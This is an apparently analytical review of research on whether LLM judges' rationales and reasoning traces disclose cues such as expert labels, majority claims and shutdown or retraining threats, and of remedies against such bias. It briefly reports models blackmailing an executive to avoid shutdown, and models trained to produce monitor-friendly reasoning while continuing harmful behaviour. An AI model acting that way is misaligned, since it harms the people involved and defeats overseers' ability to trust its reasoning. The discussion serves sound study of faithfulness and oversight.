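Wang and colleagues told their judges to reply with a single letter, so there were no rationales to check. They examined the reasoning models' thinking traces instead.

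One printed trace concerns two short answers about what a character called Corelli has a passion for. The model writes that both contain the same facts, then cites the claim that 90% of people prefer answer A as a sign that it has missed something. After comparing the answers again, it writes that A gives more context and concludes that A is better, which matches the majority's preference. Wang and colleagues describe the process as maintaining "an illusion of independent judgment", but a reader of the trace would not be fooled, because the majority's preference is given there as the reason for the second comparison. The majority's role would be hidden from someone who saw only the letter A.

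In another trace, DeepSeek-R1 considers a question about the emancipation of Russia's serfs, which Wang and colleagues' text calls a chemistry question. The model finds evidence against the option that a Harvard professor supports but hesitates to contradict the professor. It chooses that option without much confidence, and its reasoning again includes the cue as a reason.

Wang and colleagues condensed both traces and added their own labels for each stage. The examples show that a trace can cite a majority or an expert as a reason, but the researchers do not report how many traces mention the cue. The examples are consistent with Young's finding that models acknowledge hints far more often in their traces than in their visible answers.

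### A search that found nothing in 4,560 traces

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a different kind of cue. The judges rated 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In three of the four conditions, the system prompt contained a sentence about the consequences of the scores: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

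The sentences tended to make the judges more lenient. The largest effect in the main results came when a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe without a sentence about consequences and 23.3% with the one about deployment. Averaged over the two safety benchmarks, its shifts were only 2 to 3 points. It ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these differences may be noise.

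Of the three judges, only this one produced a thinking trace. Gupta and colleagues searched its traces for words related to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning cannot detect this bias.

A result of exactly zero is suspicious because the keyword list includes ordinary words and phrases, such as "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "therefore I should". Many of the responses concern dangerous or illegal acts, and a model that reasons about thousands of them should write "consequence" at least occasionally, whether or not it is thinking about retraining. The lack of any matches suggests that the search failed or that the traces were incomplete.

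The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The detailed results for this judge add up to about 3,460 verdicts across the three conditions, not 4,560. For MT-Bench, a set of general questions, they cover only 9 to 13 responses of each type instead of 80. Some traces may therefore be missing.

A simple check would be to run the same search on traces known to mention the consequences. Gupta and colleagues could produce such traces by asking the judge to discuss the consequences before its verdict. They could also search the traces from the condition without a sentence about consequences, to see how often the ordinary words appear anyway. Until someone runs these checks, the result is weak evidence about what the judge's traces contain.

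### Rationales that mention citations

The best available figures on citations inside an answer come from *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026). The paper uses questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, and from FinQA, which involve calculations from financial reports. Judges compared two answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels, citation markers or blocks of evidence. They could choose either answer or declare a tie, and a tie was the correct verdict.

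On the HotpotQA pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. When a judge chose that answer, nearly 100% of its rationales contained words about sources or citations. The rationales often described the answer as better supported, or easier to verify or trace.

Zhao and colleagues also have evidence that these reasons were the real ones. They tested versions of the answers with only some of the additions. The judges were most attracted to answers with full citations or only source labels, and neither raw evidence nor extra length explained the whole effect. The judges had therefore named in their rationales the feature that mattered in the experiment. This supports the rationales' faithfulness much more strongly than the keyword rate alone.

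The keyword rate has little value by itself, because a keyword list matches both "the sources make this answer easier to verify" and "the sources add nothing, but this answer is clearer". Someone has to read the rationales to tell them apart. It would also help to compare the rate with the rate for ties, where the citations did not decide the verdict. If the same words were nearly as common in ties, they would show only that the judge had detected the citations.

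The contrast with Marioriyad and colleagues' labels is still large. GPT-4o never mentioned that an expert had supposedly written an answer, while all three of Zhao and colleagues' judges almost always mentioned sources when they chose the answer that displayed them. The judges differ, but whether the cue is part of the answer may matter more. A citation is part of the answer being assessed, and being easy to check is an accepted reason to prefer an answer. A note about the author is outside the answer, so a rationale that gave it as a reason would show that the judge had assessed something else.

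### The missing rates

No published study appears to report how often LLM judges' rationales acknowledge invented citations, majority claims or changes of emotional tone. Zhao and colleagues used source labels, which differ from the invented books and quotations in CALM. Koo and colleagues and Yin and colleagues prohibited explanations in their tests, and Ye and colleagues printed only individual cases.

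The experiment by Lukassen and colleagues could supply all three rates. Their seven judges explained every verdict, producing about 93,000 rationales for prompts with a cue. For each cue, it would be enough for two people to code a few hundred rationales where the verdict changed and as many where it stayed the same, without knowing which were which. They would also need to code rationales written without the cue, to see how often judges use the same phrases anyway.

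For tone, the coders should record the reason the rationale gives as well as whether it mentions the cue. A judge that rejects an angry answer might call it rude, which names the cue, or less accurate, which is false if both answers state the same facts. A simple acknowledgment rate would group the accuracy claim with praise for the other answer's clarity because neither mentions tone, although only the accuracy claim is wrong about the facts.

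## What a rationale's silence shows

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 3,400 rationales without naming a label, although the labels shifted their verdicts. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the rationales are unfaithful. Written out for a single verdict, the argument is:

1. The cue changed this verdict.
2. A faithful rationale names whatever changed the verdict.
3. This rationale does not name the cue.
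4. Therefore, this rationale is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to doubt.

### Which verdicts the cue changed

GPT-4o's 18-point shift towards the expert label shows that the labels changed some verdicts, but not which ones. If GPT-4o preferred the same answer in both runs, the label may have made no difference to that pair, and a rationale that omits it may be complete. If the verdicts differed, the label is more likely to have had an effect, but the difference may still be due to chance.

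A tester can learn more by running one item many times. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model answer each exam question 100 times with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer, and 100 times without the hint. They kept the 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common.

The same method works for judges. Suppose a judge picks answer B in 30 of 100 runs without a label, and in 50 of 100 runs when B has an expert label. At least 20 of those 50 verdicts then depend on the label, but nobody can tell which 20. A single rationale that praises B and omits the label has at least a 40% chance of leaving out something that changed the verdict. If the counts were 2 and 98 instead, almost every rationale for B should mention the label. (With 100 runs of each kind, a measured difference of 20 points could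 reflect a true difference of anywhere from about 7 to 33.)

### What a short rationale can leave out

No rationale can name every cause of a verdict, because the verdict also depends on the wording of the instructions, the order of the answers and everything the model learned in training. Barez and colleagues therefore require a rationale to include only the critical causes, described well enough to serve as a simplified causal model.

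It is not obvious which causes of a verdict are critical. Suppose a judge's impression of two answers amounts to 50 points for A and 48 for B, and an expert label adds 3 points to B, so B wins by 51 to 50. The label changed the outcome, but B's 48 points for content were just as necessary, since the label would not have made a much worse answer win. A rationale that praises B's content without mentioning the label names real causes but omits the one that changed the outcome.

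Despite this omission, a reader can still learn from the rationale what is good about B. But a reader who wants to know whether B would have won without its label gets no usable answer and will probably guess wrong. An auditor needs to know whether the label changed the result, so the second premise is reasonable in an audit, even for a one-sentence rationale.

### When the cue changes how the content looks

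In the points example, the label and the content contribute separately. But a label could also make the content itself seem better.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed people one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one interview and cold in the other. People who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. A viewer who disliked him and blamed his accent could be completely sincere, since the accent did bother them, though only because of his manner.

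An expert label may make an explanation seem clearer in the same way. The judge would then correctly report that it based its verdict on clarity, but not that the label made the explanation seem clear.

Macar and colleagues found something similar when a model screened job applicants. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate, and only the name on the résumé changed. It wrote 500 reasoning texts for each version of each résumé. The reasons it gave were about the résumé's content, such as the candidate being overqualified, but it gave them at different rates for names that suggested a Black woman and names that suggested a White man. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. That figure may be too high because it comes from a regression on which sentences appeared, so sentences that only lead up to an announced decision could count as reasons.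 The result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

In the experiment with exam questions, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that had reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, pasted the beginning of it into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint slightly biases genuine reasoning at many steps. The gradual increase is weak evidence for this, because any argument for an answer, honest or not, should make a reader who hasn't seen the hint more likely to choose it. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign of second thoughts, 30% less often when it had the hint, which is stronger evidence.

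These models reasoned before they answered, but Marioriyad and colleagues' judges gave the verdict first, so the label could not have affected the verdict through their written reasons. It could have done so through an unwritten impression of the answers, but finding out would require examining the model's internal activity.

### Rationales that partly disclose the cue

The third premise assumes that a judge either names the cue or doesn't, but a judge that calls an answer "more authoritative" may have disclosed part of the label's influence. Researchers disagree about such cases even when they read the same texts. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the professor hint, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, barely better than chance.

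Testing what a reader learns from the rationale avoids having to decide which words count as disclosing the cue. Hase and Potts give a second model the first model's reasoning and ask it to predict the answer the first model would give without the cue. They compare this prediction with one made from the answer alone. The reasoning disclosed something useful if it makes the prediction more accurate, and misled the second model if it makes the prediction less accurate.

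Applied to judges, this test would give a rationale partial credit for saying "more authoritative" if the phrase helped readers predict that the verdict depended on the label. It would also credit a rationale that only called the comparison very close, since readers would then expect the verdict to change easily. So the test measures how well a rationale helps readers predict changes in the verdict, which is slightly different from whether it names the cause.

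### The same praise for both answers

Swapping the labels makes it harder to argue that a judge's content reasons are sincere but incomplete. In the following invented example, a judge compares two explanations of why onions make people cry. Response 1 is two sentences long, and Response 2 is a paragraph that follows the irritating gas from the cut onion to the eye.

| Expert label on | Verdict | Rationale (invented) |
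|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Response 1 | "Response 1 is clearer. It gives the cause in two sentences, without unnecessary detail." |
| Response 2 | Response 2 | "Response 2 is clearer. It explains each step, so the reader can see how the gas reaches the eye." |

Suppose repeated runs have confirmed that the verdict follows the label. Neither response's text changes between runs, so Response 1 cannot be clearer than Response 2 in one run and less clear in the other. At least one rationale is therefore wrong about the texts. Response 1 was also just as clear when it lost the second run as when it won the first, so its clarity cannot be enough to explain why it won.

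Both rationales could be sincere, but the reasons they give about content would still not be enough to explain the judge's choice. One possibility is that "clearer" meant brief in one rationale and thorough in the other, so both are true. In that case, the judge's standard changed with the label, and neither rationale mentions this. The other possibility is the halo effect, in which the labeled response really did seem clearer each time. Both rationales would then be honest reports of an impression, but at least one impression was wrong because of the label.

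The swap alone does not show which rationale is incomplete. If the judge picks Response 1 in 95 of 100 runs without labels, the first rationale may be a fair account, while the second leaves out what influenced the choice.

Neither paper by Marioriyad and colleagues compares the two rationales for the same pair, so it is unknown how often their judges contradicted themselves this way. A tester could take the pairs whose verdicts reliably follow the label and count how often the judge credits both responses with the same advantage.

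### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Researchers have argued about the same inference for reasoning in general. An early forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, says that in Turpin and colleagues' experiment the answer changes while the written reasoning stays roughly constant, which would mean that the hint bypasses the reasoning. In July 2025, the first version of Barez and colleagues' paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability*, objected to the common practice of treating written reasoning as an explanation of the model's behavior. In August, METR replied to the broader line of research that reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it omits some relevant factors.

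The most direct challenge came in December 2025 from Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They gave three small models a hint and found that at least 80% of the explanations for hinted answers did not name it. To test whether these explanations still mattered to the answers, they replaced them with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%.

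They also split the hint's effect into two parts. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question x and reasoning c. Adding a subscript h for the versions produced with the hint,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the original question but swapping in reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint and that does not mention it. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every model and set of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. This is good evidence against the view that the hint bypasses the reasoning.

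The indirect effect is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful. If a model decided on the professor's answer at once and then invented a persuasive argument for it, that argument would also raise the answer's probability when pasted into a prompt without the hint. The effect shows that the text can move the model towards an answer, but not that the text describes how the model first reached it.

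Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models leave out the hint because explanations are short, so more attempts should reveal it. They generated 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations names the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this reached almost 90% at k = 16. But if each explanation names the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

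1 − (1 − p)^k

If each explanation independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 89%. This chance rises with the number of attempts whenever the chance per attempt is above zero, so the rise does not show that the silent explanations were merely compressed. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, the small models' rates hardly rose, which suggests that the chance per attempt was close to zero. Someone reading a judge's rationale normally sees only one attempt.

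The count also depends on a model that decided whether each explanation named the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked its decisions by hand and found that only 36% of the explanations it flagged named the hint, and that it missed 69% of the explanations that did. They repeated the two tests of whether explanations matter on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and got the same result. However, this does not correct the estimates for repeated attempts.

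Barez and colleagues answered in the November 2026 version of their paper. They accept that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They also distinguish explanations that are "lossy, not false" from those that actively mislead, and count cases where a hint drives the answer as actively misleading.

The dispute is partly about the definition of faithfulness. Both sides agree that explanations that don't mention the cue leave out an influential cause. Zaman and Srivastava call this incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, while Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness. Their factual disagreement is about whether the stated reasons are real. A missing cause is a problem under either definition for someone auditing a judge.

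### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists had a similar debate about people. In a well-known experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, and none gave its position as a reason, according to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. LLM judges with a position bias behave similarly when they praise the quality of whichever answer came first.

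The experiment is part of the evidence for a general claim that Nisbett and Wilson made in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people asked why they did something often use theories they already hold to judge which causes would be plausible, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Their reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

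This fits much of what judges write. Judges often name citations, which are a plausible reason to prefer an answer, and Qwen3 mentioned authors' education far more often when judging explanations than when judging stories. But a judge that honestly reported its reasons might show the same pattern if it relied on cues more when they were plausible. Telling these two explanations apart requires cases where an implausible cue has a large effect, such as the date labels that shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories.

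In later experiments on choice blindness, researchers covertly gave people an option they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. According to *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, people missed the switch in 79.6% of cases and explained a choice they had not made. Johansson (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of these explanations with explanations of real choices and found very few differences. So, at least in people, a fluent and specific explanation is little evidence that the reasons in it are real.

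*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion, arguing that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the stockings and finding one pair nicer, without knowing that its position made it seem nicer. On this view, the stocking experiment shows that people can be unaware of a cause, but leaves open whether they can observe their own deliberation. Similarly, a judge that cites clarity can be reporting its impression accurately even if a label caused that impression, but not if it never assessed clarity.

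Barez and colleagues argue that faithfulness is reasonable to ask of a model despite the human parallel, partly because training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and partly because researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internal activity in ways they are not allowed to inspect a person's. Testers can also use a simpler check by having a judge choose again as if for the first time, as often as they like, which is impossible with a shopper who has already seen the stockings.

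### Omission, false reasons and concealment

People who call a rationale unfaithful may mean any of three things, which need different evidence.

| Conclusion | What a tester must show | Evidence about LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale omits a cause | The cue changed the verdict, and the rationale does not name it | Strong for some labels |
| The rationale states false causes | The stated reasons did not produce the verdict | Suggestive |
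| The judge conceals a cause | The judge has information about the cue's influence and withholds it from the reader | Very weak |

The label experiments support the first conclusion when the verdicts shift more than chance can explain and the rationales hardly ever mention the label. They then show that many rationales are affected, though they don't identify every one.

Omission is not enough to establish the second, because the stated reasons may have contributed too. Barez and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included the value 0.8 and ended at 4. The derivation presented 0.8 as a reason for the answer, but an analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8.

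Macar and colleagues tested models' stated reasons without looking inside the models. In their scenario, an AI agent learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him, and their reasoning included sentences that put their own survival above ethics. When the researchers made the models rewrite their reasoning from that point, the survival sentences disappeared easily, and their absence hardly changed how often the models went on to blackmail him. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. This suggests that survival was not the reason for the blackmail, though a motive could persist after the sentence expressing it is gone.

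A similar test for judges would change the quality that the rationale praises. If a judge prefers an answer "because of its worked example", the tester can remove the example and rerun the comparison. If the result never changes, the example was probably not needed for the verdict. If the judge reasons before its verdict, the tester could also alter the reasoning, but should let the judge generate the replacement. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had almost no effect on decisions, while sentences with the same meaning generated by the model in that context had large effects.

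The most serious charge against a judge is that it conceals a label's influence, and this charge has the least support. A judge may omit the label because it has no usable information about that influence, or because the prompt asked for only a brief reason. Young's comparison of thinking traces with visible answers shows that models sometimes had this information, but not that they deliberately withheld it.

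If a model hid embarrassing influences, it should mention the worst ones least often. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Neither study involved judges, so neither rules out that some judges conceal their reasons.

A better test would change only the consequences of disclosing a cue. The tester could tell the judge in one prompt that it may use author labels, and in another that a reviewer will reject any verdict based on them. Both prompts would include a request for every factor behind the verdict. If the labels moved the verdicts equally in both conditions but the rationales mentioned them only in the first, concealment would be a much more likely explanation. The tester would have to check that the effect was equal, because the warning itself could change it.

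### Screening judges by reading their reasons

A rationale that names a cue is much more informative than one that does not. Suppose a cue changes 20% of a judge's verdicts, and the judge's rationales name it in 10% of those cases and in 1% of the others. A rationale that names the cue then raises the probability that the cue changed the verdict from 20% to 71%, while one that omits it lowers the probability only to 18.5%.

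If the judge named the cue in 90% of the cases where it mattered, silence would be reassuring, because the estimate would fall to 2.5%. To learn how often the judge names a cue that matters, a developer has to change the cue, find the verdicts that depend on it, and check whether their rationales mention it, rather than just read more rationales.

Rationales can also mislead a developer who is choosing between judges. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped date labels on factual explanations, Qwen3's choices shifted by 32 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 30, but only Qwen3 mentioned the dates in its rationales. A developer who read only the rationales would reject Qwen3 and keep GPT-4o, although the labels affected both about equally.

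Training a judge until its rationales no longer mention irrelevant cues carries the same risk. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such reasoning but continued the harmful behavior. A developer who wants a judge to ignore author labels should therefore choose one whose verdicts stay the same when the labels are swapped, and use its rationales to find other cues to test.

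## Whether warnings and second looks help

A remedy for a judge that follows a cue can aim either to stop the cue from changing the verdict or to make the rationale report the cue when it does. Achieving one does not achieve the other. For example, a judge may write that it is siding with the expert and still let the expert's opinion change its verdict.

Most published remedies are meant to correct the judge's verdict. Yin and colleagues prohibited explanations and Wang and colleagues asked for a single letter, so neither experiment can show how a remedy affects the judge's explanations.

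### Three ways to correct a verdict

The simplest remedy is a warning in the judge's instructions. In their warning about authority, Yin and colleagues define the bias, then state that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct. They also instruct the judge not to mark an answer down for lacking citations or sounding unsure.

Self-review takes three steps. First, the judge chooses an answer using the ordinary prompt. The same model then receives the question, the answers, its choice and a definition of the bias, and analyzes whether the choice shows that bias. Finally, it reads this analysis and chooses again.

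A detector is a separate model that does the reviewing. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, built one in three stages:

1. They collected judges' verdicts on the same items with and without a cue. A verdict counted as biased if it was right without the cue and wrong with it.
2. A reasoning model read each cued item, the verdict, the type of bias and the judge's name, and wrote an analysis that ended in "Yes" or "No". The researchers kept about 1,670 analyses whose answer was correct.
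3. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to write such analyses.

The judge keeps its verdict if the detector outputs "No". After a "Yes", the judge receives the analysis and decides again, until the detector outputs "No" or the process reaches a set limit. Each check takes about 6.6 seconds and costs a quarter of a cent.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini compares two explanations of how the thymus differs from the thyroid, along with a claim that 90% of people prefer the shorter one, and chooses the shorter one. The detector classifies this verdict as biased, on the grounds that the longer answer has more detail and that GPT-4o-mini, as a small model, might rely on other people's opinions. GPT-4o-mini then switches to the longer answer. But the detector's conclusion is an educated guess, because it had no record of what GPT-4o-mini chooses without the claim.

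The largest detector classified 82.8% of verdicts correctly in a test where half were biased. Biased verdicts are rarer in practice. In Yang and colleagues' data, majority claims turned 12.5% of verdicts from right to wrong. If 12.5% of verdicts were biased and the detector were equally accurate on biased and unbiased ones, only about 41% of the verdicts it flagged would be biased.

### How the three compare

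Yin and colleagues tested all three remedies on the same items, using Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter detector. The table shows the share of correct verdicts when the cue was present.

| Cue | Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-review | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Authority | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
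| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Majority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Majority | GPT-OSS-120B | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Majority | Gemma 4 26B | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| Tone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| Tone | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| Tone | Gemma 4 26B | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

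The warning worked best against authority cues for every judge. Self-review beat the specially trained detector in all nine rows. Many of the other gaps are only a percentage point or two, or 5 to 10 items out of 500.

Older judges benefited less from warnings. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid specific biases, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.4% with majority claims and fell from 86.1% to 85.6% with emotional tone. With the detector, it reached 71.0% and 90.0% respectively. Showing the judge the detector's full analysis helped more than showing it only the "Yes" or "No". With majority claims, the full analysis raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.8% to 59.0%, while the "Yes" or "No" alone raised it to 53.6%.

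### Recognizing a false citation and still approving the verdict

Without a remedy, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer for 106 of the 500 authority items. The warning corrected 62 of these errors and, judging by the totals, introduced 3 new ones. Self-review corrected only 28 and introduced none.

When self-review failed, the model typically recognized the false citation but still called the verdict unbiased. In the Wakefield item, it called the research fraudulent but concluded that the judge had probably chosen the answer for its relevance, because that answer addressed the question more directly.

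The review prompt explains much of this. The reviewer has to judge whether the verdict was biased, not whether the chosen answer is true, and a judge can pick a false answer without being biased. The reviewer sees no rationale, so it has to guess why the judge chose that answer. It must also answer "No" unless there is clear, specific evidence of bias. "No" is therefore a defensible reply even when the verdict is plainly wrong.

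When the researchers told Claude that the verdict came from a different model, its final accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points on any of seven biases, so leniency towards its own verdict does not seem to be the problem. Asking the reviewer whether the cited claim is true, or deleting the citation and letting the judge choose again, seems more promising.

### Worked examples and self-reflection

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a single warning about four biases, with advice such as not trusting a statement just because an expert made it. The second was a self-reflection prompt, in which they asked the judge to check its reasoning for bias and adjust within a single pass, without naming a specific bias. The third was a set of five worked examples for each bias. Each example had a cue, the correct answer and an explanation of why the cue should not matter.

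They tested these on Truthy-DPO, one of their preference collections, and on chemistry questions. The table gives average accuracy over five judges.

| Data and cue | No cue | Cue, no remedy | Warning | Self-reflection | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy-DPO, majority | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Truthy-DPO, authority | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Chemistry, majority | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
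| Chemistry, authority | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

Cues caused a substantial loss in only two of the four rows. The warning recovered nearly all of the loss in both, and self-reflection did so in chemistry. Wang and colleagues chose these datasets as the most vulnerable, but Truthy-DPO had shown the smallest loss from majority claims among their four preference datasets.

With worked examples, accuracy on Truthy-DPO ended 10 to 13 points above its level without the cue. Removing the cue's influence should only return accuracy to roughly that level, and the authority cue had lowered accuracy there by only 1 point. The examples may have made the judges better at the task in general. They may also have taught the judges to reject the endorsed answer, which is wrong in the printed examples and in every test item. With two answers to choose from, a judge that always does this scores 100%.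 Running the same prompt on items without a cue would help separate the two explanations.

### Better judgment or avoidance of the cue

The same doubt applies to the detector. Yang and colleagues report accuracy with the cue and what they call consistency, the share of items a judge gets right both with and without the cue. With majority claims, the detector raised accuracy by 9.9 points on average but consistency by only 4.1. The other 5.8 points come from items the judges had got wrong even without the claim. For Llama 3.1 405B, these items account for 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained in accuracy.

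Correcting those verdicts is useful, but it does not undo the effect of the claim. The detector's analysis may help a judge compare the answers, or the detector may have learned that a verdict agreeing with the majority is wrong, as it was for every item in its training and test data. The surplus is smaller for emotional tone, where accuracy rose by 8.5 points and consistency by 5.9.

For this reason, Yin and colleagues' high scores with majority claims are questionable. They reused Yang and colleagues' items, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had chosen the better answer only 55.8% of the time with the claim present. The pairs are therefore probably not easy, but the three newer judges matched the human votes in 88% to 95% of cases, more often than people usually match each other. The newer models may have seen the votes in training. They may also be rejecting whichever answer the majority is said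 to prefer.

Putting the cue on the better answer in half of the items would expose a judge that marks down whichever answer carries the cue. Lukassen and colleagues' tests with invented citations revealed this pattern. The median typed decision model scored 81% with the citation on the worse answer and 41% with it on the better one. A remedy should raise accuracy in both placements, or at least not lower it in either.

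### When nobody knows the cue in advance

Yin and colleagues' warnings closely describe the cues in their own test. The majority warning gives "90% of people prefer..." as an example of a claim to ignore, which is almost the same as the sentence they inserted. The authority warning covers both edits that produced the benchmark, the citations in the wrong answers and the casual or unsure wording of the correct ones. Claude therefore reached 90.6% accuracy with a prompt that described the cue being tested, but a developer rarely knows which cue a set of answers contains.

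For self-review, Yin and colleagues did test less specific versions on Claude:

| Self-review prompt | Authority | Majority | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-review | 78.8% | 95.4% | 86.4% |
| Asks about "any systematic bias" | 80.8% | 95.4% | 90.2% |
| Defines all seven biases | 84.4% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Names the one bias in the test | 84.4% | 97.4% | 89.8% |

With citations, the general question kept only about a third of the gain, while the list of seven definitions kept all of it. A developer could realistically use a list, though it only covers known biases. Nobody ran the same comparison for warnings.

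An instruction to ignore something can also fail. CALM's prompt includes an instruction to disregard the order of the answers, and all eight of Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models still had a position bias. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removed the bias by construction, but required twice as many calls to the judge. Developers can often remove the effect of other cues too, by deleting an author label or a majority claim before the judge reads the prompt, which is more reliable than a warning. Warnings are more useful for cues that are part of the answer, such as a citation within an argument or an angry tone.

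### What a warning costs when the citation is real

When a judge cannot tell from the text which of two answers is true and only one has a citation, following the citation makes it right as often as cited answers are right, while ignoring it makes it right half the time. In Yin and colleagues' benchmark the cited answer is never right, so distrusting the citation always helps. But if real references accompany the true answer in 80% of such cases, ignoring them lowers the judge's accuracy on these pairs from 80% to 50%, and always choosing the uncited answer lowers it to 20%.

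The warning only tells a judge to ignore references. A judge that did this would also stop penalizing good answers for having them, which would help the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, but one that took the warning as a reason for suspicion would penalize those answers more. Yin and colleagues did not test the warning with a citation on the correct answer or with real citations, so we don't know how much it would harm judgments in those cases. A fair test would use four kinds of pair, with a real or an invented reference on the right or the wrong answer.

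### Recording the evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a different remedy, requiring the judge to write down its evidence before stating a preference. Five small judges (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B) compared two summaries of each of 1,000 documents. In the main experiments, one language model wrote both summaries with the same content in different words. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

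Each pair appeared under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- True: summary 1 has the label of a language model, and summary 2 that of a traditional extraction program.
- Flipped: the labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries have credible badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and may revise.

(The names come from pairs that really had two kinds of author. When one model wrote both summaries, the "true" labels are false too.)

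The judges used three protocols. In the direct protocol, they gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the criteria protocol, they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first protocol, they wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. The researchers then locked the notes, and the judges used only these to score each summary from 0 to 5. The totals determined the verdict.

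With the evidence-first protocol, the judges declared a tie in 89% of pairs on average, whichever labels they saw. With the criteria protocol, ties fell from 76% without labels to 14% with true or flipped labels. With the direct protocol, no judge declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it.

Calling a tie is the right response to near-identical summaries, so the evidence-first judges did well. But a protocol that made judges cautious about everything would produce the same result. The researchers do not report whether judges under each protocol still pick the better summary when one is clearly better.

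### Following the label or choosing the first summary

The researchers measure label-following as the share of all movement away from the blind verdicts that goes in the label's direction. Under the direct protocol, every judge scored 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with flipped ones. The verdict counts in the table contradict what these scores seem to show, that judges follow correct labels and resist misleading ones. Each count is the number of pairs, out of 1,000, in which the judge chose summary 1.

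| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Shift common to both | Shift that follows the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 360 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 340 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 290 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 490 | 0 |

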